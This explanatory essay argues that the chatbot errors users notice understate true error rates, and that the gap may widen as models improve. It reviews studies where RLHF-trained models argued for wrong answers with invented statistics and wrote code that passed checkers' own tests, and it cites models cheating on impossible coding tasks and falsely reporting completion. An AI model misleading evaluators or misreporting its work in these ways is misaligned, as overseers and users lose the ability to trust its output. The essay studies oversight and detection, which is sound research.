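# Why the errors users notice understate AI error rates, and why the gap can widen as models improve

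## What a count of noticed errors measures

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, programs that write text in reply to a request, and some of that text is false. Few people check a large sample of a chatbot's answers against good sources. Most judge a model by the mistakes they catch in use or hear others complain about, and the companies behind the chatbots watch ratings and complaints too. Judging a model this way misses the errors that nobody notices, and the share missed may grow as models get better.

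Suppose a student asks a chatbot how the Suez Canal came about. The chatbot writes five fluent paragraphs, and the fourth says the canal opened in 1867 instead of 1869. The student copies the wrong year into an essay and ends the conversation. The conversation looks like a success in the service's logs because it contains no complaint. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) sorted the failures in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations into types. They call this type "the confidence trap", in which the model confidently states something false and the user believes it.

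### From an error to a report

The wrong year enters a count only if the student reads that sentence, recognises the year as wrong and bothers to say so. Someone then has to record the objection as an error.

People often skip parts of a chatbot's answer. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) had 300 paid annotators compare pairs of answers on a page where the text stayed blurred until the mouse passed over it. The mouse rested on only 55% of the words, and the skipped words clustered near the ends of answers. The annotators often made up their minds before reaching the end. The 55% figure overstates how much they skipped, because it leaves out pauses under 160 milliseconds and people read words like "a" and "the" quickly. Still, they skipped text even though they had been told to read carefully and the answers averaged under 150 words. *Your Mouse and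 Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), which tracked gaze as well as mouse movements, also reports more attention to the early part of an answer. But people sometimes skip the beginning too. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) studied a research assistant that delivers its reports in collapsible sections. Its users skipped the introduction 43% of the time and opened sections out of order in just over half of the reports.

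The student would probably have missed the wrong year even if they had read the fourth paragraph closely. People ask questions because they do not know the answers, and 1867 looks as plausible as 1869. To recognise the error, the student would need prior knowledge, a second source, or a contradiction elsewhere in the text. Google PAIR's *Errors + Graceful Failure*, a guide for designers of AI products, uses the term "background errors" for errors that neither the user nor the system notices, such as a wrong search result that the user cannot identify as wrong. The guide warns that user feedback is unlikely to reveal them and that a team needs a separate process of quality checks. A more convenient feedback button would not help, because users cannot report errors they have not noticed.

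Users who spot an error mostly don't report it with the feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Nam and colleagues explain that people have little motive to interrupt their work. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found 65 clicks on the dislike button in 40,000 sampled sessions with a Chinese assistant.

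A tally of clicks misses the objections users make by typing in the chat that an answer is wrong. The same 40,000 sessions contained 199 typed complaints, three times the number of dislikes. In the Google logs, an automatic reading of tone found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns, more than ten times the share that received a thumbs up or thumbs down. An irritated tone is weak evidence of an error, but a company that counts only clicks misses the chance to check for one. According to Potts and Sudhof, product teams generally monitor figures such as completion rates, response times and satisfaction scores, none of which would show that an answer gave the wrong year.

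The losses compound. If half of all errors got through each of the four steps, one in sixteen would reach the count.

### Rates, audits and judges

Suppose a service gives 1,000 answers in a day, and 80 of them contain an error. Its **true error rate** is 8%, whether or not anyone notices. If users recognise a real error in 20 of the answers, the **noticed error rate** is 2%. If they flag 10 answers as wrong, the **reported error rate** is 1%, which counts every flag, right or wrong. If four of the flags fall on correct answers, those four are **false flags**. In a typical case described by Google PAIR, a calendar program adds a friend's flight from a confirmation email, as its makers intended, and the user takes the unwanted entry for a mistake.

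The **detection rate** is the share of actual errors that a person or check catches. Counting one error per answer, the users above caught 20 of 80 errors, or 25%. A historian would do better than the student at checking the Suez answer, so the detection rate depends on both the reader and the kind of error. A **subtle error** is one with a low detection rate among the people who normally read the answer. Of the wrong dates 1867 and 1969, only 1867 is a subtle error for the student.

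All these rates also depend on what one counts. In figures OpenAI published in 2025 for ordinary ChatGPT traffic, 22.0% of answers from its o3 model and 20.6% of those from GPT-4o contained at least one major false claim, which makes o3 look slightly worse. Counting individual claims makes o3 look slightly better, with 12.7% incorrect compared with 12.9% for GPT-4o. The true error rate as defined here is a share of answers, so a long answer with one error counts as much as a short answer that is entirely wrong. The count also needs a rule for refusals. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* separates abstentions from errors, since answering "I don't know" when the student asks when the canal opened makes no false claim, even if it helps the student little.

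A log doesn't show the true error rate, so estimating it requires an **audit**, a careful check of answers chosen by a stated sampling rule, whether or not anyone complained. For example, a historian could draw 200 of last week's history answers at random and look up every date in an encyclopedia. The encyclopedia's date is the **reference answer**, the one treated as correct for scoring. It can itself be wrong, and a misprint would make a correct answer look like an error.

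Because experts are slow and expensive, many evaluations use an **AI judge**, a language model that decides whether another model's answer is right, for instance by comparing the year in the Suez answer with the encyclopedia's. Like any other reader, a judge has a detection rate. Hong and colleagues gave 26 models real conversations and had them predict whether the user had been content. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the good interactions and 61.5% of the bad ones. DeepSeek V3 recognised 11.6% of the bad ones. Most of the failures in those bad interactions were problems like long-windedness and lack of tact, so the percentages do not carry over to wrong dates. The lean toward approval still matters, because a judge that approves too readily leaves errors uncounted, as a silent user does.

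An audit differs from a review of complaints in how its cases are sampled. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant in 2026, it reported 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It had used a similar set for GPT-5.4. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* quotes the company as saying that single claims were 33% less likely to be false than its predecessor's, and whole answers 18% less likely to contain any error. The system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document that OpenAI published with that model, also has a section on cases flagged by users. Such tests are useful, and a checker may well find subtle errors in the new model's answers to the old questions. But the questions come only from conversations in which somebody already suspected an error, so the student's conversation about Suez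 could never have been included.

### The informal channels

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from the few users who choose to give them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, cautions that these users are self-selected and that their ratings probably over-represent exchanges that were notably helpful or notably bad. A thumbs-down also doesn't show why the user disliked the answer. Among the bad interactions that Hong and colleagues collected, the most common fault was verbosity.

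Users usually say nothing about an answer, and it would be a mistake to count all of that silence as either success or failure. Often they are silent because they are satisfied. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) finds positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages and explains that people tend to end the conversation once they have what they came for. But a user who gives up also leaves without comment, which Potts and Sudhof call "the walkaway", and so does the student with the wrong year.

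Some companies and researchers measure user behaviour instead. Users of the research assistant rated fewer than 2% of its reports, so Haddad and colleagues used clicks on links to the cited papers as their main sign of success. Such signals are plentiful but hard to interpret. A user may share an answer to praise it or to complain about it. Experienced users of the assistant's paper-finding tool clicked fewer links, apparently because they had already learned enough from the list of results.

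Complaints to customer service record errors that caused someone enough trouble to write a message. They omit errors that users didn't notice and errors that users noticed but didn't bother to report. Errors discovered later are also less likely to be reported. If a chatbot gives a student the wrong year for an essay and a teacher corrects it a week later, the student gets the blame, and the company that runs the chatbot doesn't hear about the error.

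On social media, people report an error only if it seems worth posting about. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 137,154 posts from the main Reddit forum about ChatGPT, cites earlier research in which novelty and strong feeling drove what people posted. It also notes that Reddit's users skew young, male, white and educated. A topic may get fewer posts there simply because it has become ordinary. Still, a complaint on such a forum can hint at errors the poster missed. About a month after GPT-5 came out, Al-Sibai's *GPT-5 Is Making Huge Factual Errors, Users Say* reported on users who had noticed factual mistakes in the model's answers. One of them wondered how often they had skipped the check and believed a false answer.

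Personal trials avoid the recognition problem when people test a model with questions they can already answer, but the sample is small and unusual. A model that errs in 5% of its answers will answer ten independent questions correctly about 60% of the time, and a clean run then feels like proof of reliability. The questions a person can grade are also, almost by definition, the ones they least need help with.

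Public voting sites ask visitors to compare answers. On compar:IA, run by the French Ministry of Culture, a visitor puts one prompt to two anonymous models, reads the answers side by side, and can vote for one or declare a tie. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) found that visitors cast a final vote in 36% of conversations and reacted to a single message in 13%. A vote records which answer the visitor preferred, and a missing vote provides even less information. If both answers give the same wrong date for a canal, the vote can't reveal the error.

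Voters also react to things other than the text. For a time, compar:IA sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of displaying the words as the model wrote them, as it normally does. Chen and colleagues compared 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. The texts won 57% of their decisive votes when they appeared gradually and 29% when they appeared all at once. Voters were also about 7 percentage points more likely to label a text "incorrect" when it appeared all at once. Whatever voters were reacting to, the texts contained the same errors both times, so a count of "incorrect" labels would have wrongly shown a difference in accuracy.

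### Level and trend

The errors users notice understate the true error rate. Every noticed error is a real one, so the noticed error rate cannot exceed the true rate, and it is lower if users miss even one faulty answer. An audit of one model, compared with what users noticed in the same answers, is enough to measure the gap. The reported error rate could be above or below the true rate, because users also flag correct answers. A very accurate service with impatient users could collect more flags than it makes errors.

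The other claim is that noticed errors understate true errors by a larger factor as models improve, because the conspicuous mistakes may disappear first and leave the subtle ones behind. Suppose an older model has a true error rate of 8% and a noticed rate of 2%, and its successor has a noticed rate of 1%. That noticed rate is consistent with different true rates. If the successor's true rate is 4%, the factor is still four, and users are right that errors have halved, although they badly underestimate how many remain. If the true rate is 6%, the factor has grown to six, and users think errors have halved when they have fallen by only a quarter.

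Showing that the gap widens as models improve therefore requires audits of at least two models, with similar users asking similar questions, because a change in the users can look like a change in the errors. Among r/ChatGPT posts asking for help, Dai and colleagues found that the share about ChatGPT not working as expected rose from 17% in January 2023 to 32% in November 2025, which they attribute to firmer expectations. Changes in users' habits can also narrow the gap. Users of the research assistant's question-answering tool clicked on the evidence behind its claims 27% more often by their fourth query than at their first, and people who check more presumably catch more errors. If auditors also miss a larger share of the newer model's errors, their audit will understate how far the gap has widened. Potts and Sudhof found that 79% of failures in conversations from 2023 and 2024 drew no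 visible reaction, but a large gap for a single generation of models is evidence only of the gap's size, not of a trend.

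## Why the noticed share can fall as a model improves

Users can notice a smaller share of a new model's errors even if it makes fewer errors of every kind. Whether they do depends on which errors disappear.

Let *e* be the true error rate and *d* the users' average detection rate over all the model's errors. Then:

noticed error rate = *e* × *d*

The true error rate is the noticed rate multiplied by 1/*d*, where *d* is the detection rate. If users catch half of the errors, this **correction factor** is two. The factor depends only on *d*, so whether the proportional gap widens as models improve depends on whether *d* falls.

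Reports need a second term, because users also flag correct answers. If *f* is the share of correct answers that they flag, and if they report every error they notice, then:

reported error rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

The assumption that users report every error they notice is optimistic, since they rarely click the feedback buttons. If they leave some noticed errors unreported, the first term would be smaller.

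### An example with two kinds of error

Suppose an old model makes an obvious error in 10% of its answers, such as dating the Suez Canal to 1969, and a subtle error in another 4%, such as dating it to 1867. Users catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. A new model makes obvious errors in 1% of its answers and subtle errors in 3%, and users still catch the same share of each kind.

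| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors (users catch 80%) | 10% | 1% |
| Subtle errors (users catch 10%) | 4% | 3% |
| True error rate | 14% | 4% |
| Noticed error rate | 8.4% | 1.1% |
| Unnoticed errors, as a share of answers | 5.6% | 2.9% |
| Share of errors caught (*d*) | 60% | 27.5% |
| Correction factor (1/*d*) | 1.7 | 3.6 |

Noticed errors have fallen by 87% and true errors by 71%. Users who judge by the mistakes they catch will think the new model errs about an eighth as often as the old one, when it errs more than a quarter as often. Users are as careful as before, but the detection rate fell because the share of errors that are obvious dropped from 71% to 25%.

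The new model is still much better, and the gap between true and noticed errors has shrunk from 5.6 to 2.9 percentage points, although the correction factor has grown. The gap in percentage points is the number of errors a user will miss, on average, in a hundred answers. The correction factor matters when users judge the model by the mistakes they catch. Heavier use can cancel the improvement, since a person who asks the new model twice as many questions will miss slightly more errors than before.

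### When the claims fail

Real errors vary widely in how easy they are to catch, but the same rule applies. If a new model removes errors without adding new ones, the detection rate falls when the removed errors were easier to catch, on average, than the old model's errors overall. In the example, users had caught 73% of the errors that disappeared, compared with 60% of all the old model's errors.

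If both kinds of error halve instead, the new model has a true error rate of 7% and a noticed rate of 4.2%. Users still catch 60% of errors, so they judge the improvement correctly. If obvious errors halve and subtle errors fall from 4% to 1%, users catch 68% of the remaining errors, and the model has improved by more than they think.

Improvements sometimes remove subtle errors before obvious ones. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 Instant, it showed the new model and its predecessor checking a student's faulty algebra. Both responses began by calling the work correct, then found that the student's solution, *x* = 3, did not fit the equation. The older model concluded that the equation had no real solution, which is false but would sound plausible to a student. The newer one found the mistake in the algebra and solved the equation. Its response still contained the obvious error, because its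 later lines contradicted its opening, but not the subtle one. This is a single example that the company picked to advertise the model, but it shows that a model better at checking its own work can remove errors its users would have missed.

The detection rate can also fall when the mix of errors stays the same. Suppose obvious and subtle errors both halve, but users check less carefully and now catch only 60% of the obvious ones and 5% of the subtle ones. They catch 44% of all errors, down from 60%.

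The rate of noticed errors always understates the true error rate, but the rate of reports can exceed it, because users also flag some correct answers. Rearranging the second formula shows that this happens when *e* is below *f* / (1 − *d* + *f*). If users notice 27.5% of errors, as with the new model, and flag 1% of correct answers, the threshold is about 1.4%. Users would then flag almost 1.3% of the answers from a model that errs in 1% of them.

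At the new model's actual error rate of 4%, users would flag about 2.1% of answers, and nearly half of those flags would be mistaken. False flags become slightly more common as a model improves, because users see more correct answers that they could wrongly flag. A company that watched only its reported error rate would see it level off near 1% and might conclude that progress had stopped.

### Why obvious errors might go first

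Developers can fix the errors that users report, but users report only the errors they notice. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), which announced a ChatGPT update focused on tone, relevance and conversational flow, says the model "directly reflects user feedback". OpenAI also uses complaints about factual errors. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on conversations in which users had flagged an error, measuring whether the model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

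OpenAI's figures for four models show no pattern of errors falling fastest in flagged conversations. One would expect that pattern if developers mainly fixed what users complained about. The table gives the fall in factual errors relative to earlier models, on high-stakes questions (medicine, law and finance) and in flagged conversations. The GPT-5.3 figures come from eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives*, and the GPT-5.6 figures from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026).

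| Model | High-stakes questions | Flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant, with web search | 26.8% | 22.5% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, without web search | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 52.5% | 37.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | over 60% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 60% | about 60% |

High-stakes questions may have been easier to improve on. The GPT-5.6 tests allow a fairer comparison, because they include a set of prompts that represent ordinary conversations heavy in facts. Errors on those prompts fell by about 60% for Sol and 30% for Luna, the same as in the flagged conversations. This is only weak evidence against the argument, because the tests count every error in an answer to a flagged question, including errors that no user had noticed. The AI judge that counted the errors had web access but may also miss subtle ones. Still, the figures are what we would expect if most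 improvements, such as better use of web search, fix reported and unreported errors together.

Training may favour subtle errors before a model is released. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). When a rater spots an error, they mark the answer down and training makes similar answers rarer, but errors the rater misses go unpenalised. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that the remaining errors are therefore concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and that the same pressure could make errors harder to spot over time. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) found in experiments that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing.

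How strongly training selects for subtle errors depends on who or what checks the answers. A historian with an encyclopedia would mark down a slightly wrong date, such as 1867, as readily as an obviously wrong one, such as 1969. When a program can check the answers, as in much of mathematics, training need not depend on human approval at all. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If they are right, training should select for subtle errors more strongly in advice and research summaries than in algebra.

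People also give better models harder work. Someone who once asked a chatbot for dates may now ask for a market analysis or a working program, and may be less able to judge the result. Wen and colleagues make this point about complex tasks in general. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends it to AI agents, which carry out many steps on a user's behalf, and argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the output alone.

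Hard tasks can also bring out worse behaviour. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported having finished in 29% of samples. A user who cannot read code may be unable to tell that such a report is false, although they concede that people can still catch many current errors fairly easily. An experiment that gives an old and a new model the same questions will miss the effect of harder tasks, because its questions don't get harder.

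Users may become less watchful as a model improves, because a person who has found the last fifty answers correct has less reason to check the next one. Checking less can be sensible. When the true error rate falls from 14% to 4%, an hour of equally careful checking covers the same number of answers but finds less than a third as many errors. Users can also become too lax. **Automation bias** is the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence, and the **prevalence effect** is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Bowkis and colleagues add that AI can produce so much work that reviewers feel pressed to hurry.

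The quality of the writing may once have helped readers judge an answer, because a person who writes a careless paragraph about the Suez Canal may well have been careless about the dates. But a chatbot writes just as smoothly when it gives the canal's opening year as 1867 as when it gives the correct year, 1869. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbot answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, and concluded that fluency and citations can mask factual errors. Its participants were a small, specialised group from one institution. Fluency explains why readers notice few errors better than it explains why the share they notice would keep falling. Chatbots already wrote fluently in 2023, so any further decline would have to come from something that has changed since, such as longer answers or more citations.

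Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI systems to make "alien mistakes", which a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, a research agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being tested for scheming. But strange mistakes can also be easy to notice. *People and AI See Things Differently* (2019) describes how Amazon's Echo speakers began laughing unprompted because they mistakenly detected the command "Alexa, laugh" in apparently quiet rooms. A person would be unlikely to make that mistake, and many customers noticed it.

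### What could raise detection

A model that admits when it does not know can avoid errors that users would have missed. OpenAI compared two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer, gpt-5-thinking-mini, declined 52% and got 26% wrong, although it gave slightly fewer correct answers. Readers can rarely catch a wrong guess about an obscure fact, so when a model stops guessing, they should be able to catch a larger share of the errors that remain. When a model states a doubt, the reader also knows which sentence to check. But readers who get used to seeing doubts may assume that an answer without one is correct, and even the newer model was wrong on more than half of the questions it answered.

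Citations make checking easier. If the chatbot links its date for the Suez Canal to an encyclopedia article, the student can confirm the year in under a minute, but the link helps catch errors only if the student opens it. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* took a large number of citations as a sign of quality in itself, and readers who do the same may check less when there are more links.

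Users also learn about the subject and the model from experience. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, observes that AI is often most useful "where we're already expert enough to spot its mistakes". Users who acted on this would ask more questions from their own fields and catch more of the errors. But experience with one model can mislead people about the next. Someone who has learned to check for invented quotations may keep doing so with a model that rarely invents any, and overlook its faulty arithmetic.

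Even careful experts can find it hard to say what counts as an error in good work. In *On Working with Wizards*, Mollick describes having Claude rework a spreadsheet for teaching. He checked the result carefully because he could not see how the model had arrived at it. He would have assumed fewer business days per year, but considered this closer to a difference of opinion than a substantive error. Anyone auditing such work has to decide which disputed assumptions to count as errors.

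Automatic checkers are the most scalable of these remedies. A second model can read every answer and may catch errors that the user would never have suspected. How much it helps depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) gives bounds on the share of claims that both models get wrong when they judge the same claims. This share is at most the error rate of the more accurate model, and at least the product of the two error rates unless one model tends to be right where the other is wrong.

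Suppose one model misjudges 4% of claims and the model checking it misjudges 10%. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 0.4% of claims, so the checker exposes nine-tenths of the first model's errors. If the checker makes every mistake the first model makes, it exposes none. According to the same paper, earlier research found that models' errors are substantially correlated, and increasingly so as the models become more capable. In the paper's own experiments, reading the models' internal states instead of their written verdicts produced errors that were at least as correlated and harder to detect.

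A checker's effect on users also depends on when it runs. If it attaches a warning to a doubtful sentence, it can raise the share of errors that users catch. If it corrects answers before anyone sees them, it lowers the true error rate, but it may remove mostly obvious errors, so that users catch a smaller share of those that remain.

### The argument in AI safety writing

In *What failure looks like*, an essay on the risks of advanced AI that predates ChatGPT, Paul Christiano (2019) warned of a widening gap between what people can measure and what they want. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. Machine learning widens the gap, he argued, because it can search through a huge number of strategies for one that improves the measured figure. A police force that aimed to reduce complaints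 might eventually suppress them and hide its failures.

The reported error rate is an easy goal in Christiano's sense and the true error rate is a hard one, though he was writing about the direction of whole societies and did not discuss error rates in chatbots. He expected people to cope for a while by noticing flaws in a measure and improving it, until the systems became too complex for human reasoning to correct.

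In the comments, Donald Hobson replied that people would notice what such a system was doing. An AI set to reduce crime might make the crime report form longer, but people would quickly see why reports had fallen. They would have to patch the system many times before it found a method they didn't notice. Hobson concluded that repeated public failures would slow adoption and leave time for testing. That is a fair point about speed, but each patch removes a failure that somebody noticed, which is how the obvious errors disappear in the two-class example. Carl Shulman objected because he thought people with reasonably well-behaved AI would use it to build better AI and to undo harms such as websites that manipulate their users for clicks. Christiano's own median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

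Other researchers looked for ways to supervise a system whose work people cannot easily judge, a problem called **scalable oversight**. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to a 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues, who asked how to make good use of limited human supervision. By 2022, Bowman and colleagues had defined the problem as supervising systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. In one proposal, debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides so that a human judge has to settle only a narrow point. Other proposals break a hard task into parts that people can check. *Comprehension Audits* reports progress in limited settings but finds no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

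Bowkis and colleagues doubt that existing protocols are enough for the work that concerns them most, research by AI agents into whether the next AI system is safe. Some of the smaller parts of that research would still require difficult judgements. Combining the parts is also hard, because ten papers may all rest on the same mistaken assumption and so provide much less evidence than ten independent papers.

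Bowkis and colleagues also answer an objection from the history of science, that later work has often exposed errors everyone had missed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that mistakes in most fields are found this way, but think it too dangerous to rely on later discovery when the mistake is a false assurance that a powerful AI system is safe. The objection is stronger for everyday chatbot answers, since a wrong date or a faulty formula may be found later with little harm done, even if nobody tells the developer.

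Their paper compares AI research mainly with human research, so it does not show that people miss a larger share of a newer model's errors than of an older one's. It does suggest a way to study undetected errors now, using tasks that an expert can judge and a layperson cannot. Researchers can use the expert's verdict as the reference answer and measure how much a given form of help improves the layperson's judgement.

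## Experiments on whether people catch fewer of a better model's errors

A direct test of the trend would have comparable people check a weaker and a stronger model's answers to the same questions in the same amount of time. If the models differed only in how far their developers trained them to win approval, a lower detection rate would show the effect of that training, but would be weak evidence about a model that simply gets more questions right. The best-known experiment varied the training for approval and left ability almost the same.

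### Readers and programmers with a time limit

RLHF, the training on people's ratings, usually uses a reward model, a second program that learns from the ratings to predict what people will approve of. The model being trained can score higher by making wrong answers look right. In September 2024, Wen and colleagues tested whether this happens by showing people answers from the same model before and after RLHF.

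The experiments used two tasks with reference answers. In the reading task, the model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a difficult problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

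Each task had 250 questions. The readers were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students checked the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write their own tests and run the code. Wen and colleagues had hired 45 readers and 20 programmers but dropped those who did badly or carelessly in a practice round. The checkers earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

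Two of the three training runs were for reading. One used a reward model that imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model that drew on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two models' answers. The third run was for programming, where there were too few human ratings to build a reward model. It instead rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because programmers in a pilot had written two or three simple tests per program.

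| | Reading, trained on judgements of arguments | Reading, trained on public votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Checkers' verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that checkers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Correction factor (1/*d*) | 1.7 → 2.9 | 1.9 → 3.4 | 1.4 → 1.9 |

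Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first reading setup, the checkers' verdicts on the trained model were less accurate than a coin toss. The figures for accepted errors cover only questions that both versions got wrong, so differences in the questions don't explain why checkers accepted more of the trained model's errors. The correction factors calculated from those figures are probably too low, because they count an error as caught even when the checker answered "unsure".

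The checkers put at least as much effort into the trained model's output. Readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for 71% and 76% of the readers in the two reading setups and for 90% of the programmers, so the result was not due to a few gullible people.

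Before RLHF, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which gave the error away. After RLHF, it argued consistently for the wrong answer and supported it with invented statistics or well-chosen quotations. Its programs also became harder to read, so programmers relied more on their own few tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all of the programmer's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones. The program written before RLHF for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the programmer found its mistake because the layout was clearer.

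Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a 5,000-token passage, but the readers had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find in that time. Many chatbot users are in the same position, unlike careful reviewers. The models were also small, with seven billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and far weaker than today's chatbots.

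### A control and a failed replication

Wen and colleagues also ran a control that is more relevant to the trend. They trained the same starting models to be correct, rewarding only right answers and programs that passed every test, and had people check their output on 160 of the questions. These models did become more accurate. People accepted more of their wrong answers than before the training, but the increase was much smaller than after training for approval. On the programming task, the checkers' confidence also matched their accuracy better.

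So errors did not become much harder to catch when the model's ability rose but its training did not reward persuasion. The reading half of the control is less informative than the programming half because the training for reading rewarded only the choice of answer, so the model's explanations stayed unconvincing and many readers chose "unsure". Commercial chatbots get better at answering and explaining together, and the control cannot separate the two effects.

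Chandna, Fluri and Carroll seriously challenged the main result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 post on the blog track of a machine-learning conference. They examined the original code and found what they call major bugs, which in their view made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected the problems in one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that training on approval gives a model an incentive to mislead.

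Their criticism concerns how Wen and colleagues trained the models. The checkers did accept more of the models' wrong answers after training, so the experiment still shows that errors can become much harder to catch without any gain in ability. But because the replication failed, the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

### What experienced reviewers missed

OpenAI gave its reviewers far more time in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). They reviewed short pieces of code that ChatGPT had written and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. They could run the code and look things up. The reviewers were contractors from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers for training, and they had a median of five years' experience with Python.

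Contractors reviewed code in which other contractors had planted subtle bugs. The reviewers caught substantially fewer of the bugs than CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to write critiques, and fewer than ordinary ChatGPT. The contractors who planted them had instructions to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, so they had not chosen bugs that were easy for an AI to find. However, CriticGPT had the advantage of having been trained on bugs planted in the same way.

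In one of the study's examples, a user asked for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. This would also let through a file in a folder called "/safedir-old", a flaw that a competent reader could miss because the check looks sensible. McAleese and colleagues attribute the reviewers' poor performance mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

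They also tested the critic on bugs that raters had caught during ordinary work on ChatGPT. These were more natural than planted bugs but typically easier to spot, since a rater had already caught them. A test built from errors that people reported has the same bias, so it will make people and automatic checkers look better at finding errors than they are.

McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called "flawless", to look for errors that people had missed in practice. Most of the answers did not involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique available. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its rating substantially. In a separate exercise without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers by that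 much only 6% of the time.

The 24% is a share of the answers the critic flagged, so it does not give the error rate among all "flawless" answers. The gap between 24% and 6% also overstates how much the critiques helped people notice errors, because the critic had already picked out suspicious answers. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism. Even so, the critic found hundreds of errors that had passed human review and entered ChatGPT's training data as examples of perfect answers.

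Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than reviewers working alone. They invented fewer problems than CriticGPT did by itself, but more than unaided reviewers did. The researchers could make CriticGPT more thorough only by accepting more invented problems and trivial complaints.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), which announced the study, says that as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, "its mistakes become more subtle". OpenAI is in a good position to know, but the experiment did not test this claim, because it did not compare how well people reviewed the work of weaker and stronger models. It did vary the size of the critic model, and larger critics missed fewer planted bugs.

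OpenAI's earlier paper *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) similarly reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique. As models got larger, their critiques improved faster than their summaries. If that pattern has held, people with AI help could catch a growing share of errors even while unaided people catch a smaller share.

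### Larger models and harder questions

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from OpenAI's GPT series, Meta's LLaMA series and the open BLOOM project. The five tasks were adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming cities, answering science questions and reformatting information. Each task came in 15 phrasings and at many levels of difficulty. In one study, people estimated how hard the questions were, and in another, people judged whether the models' answers were correct.

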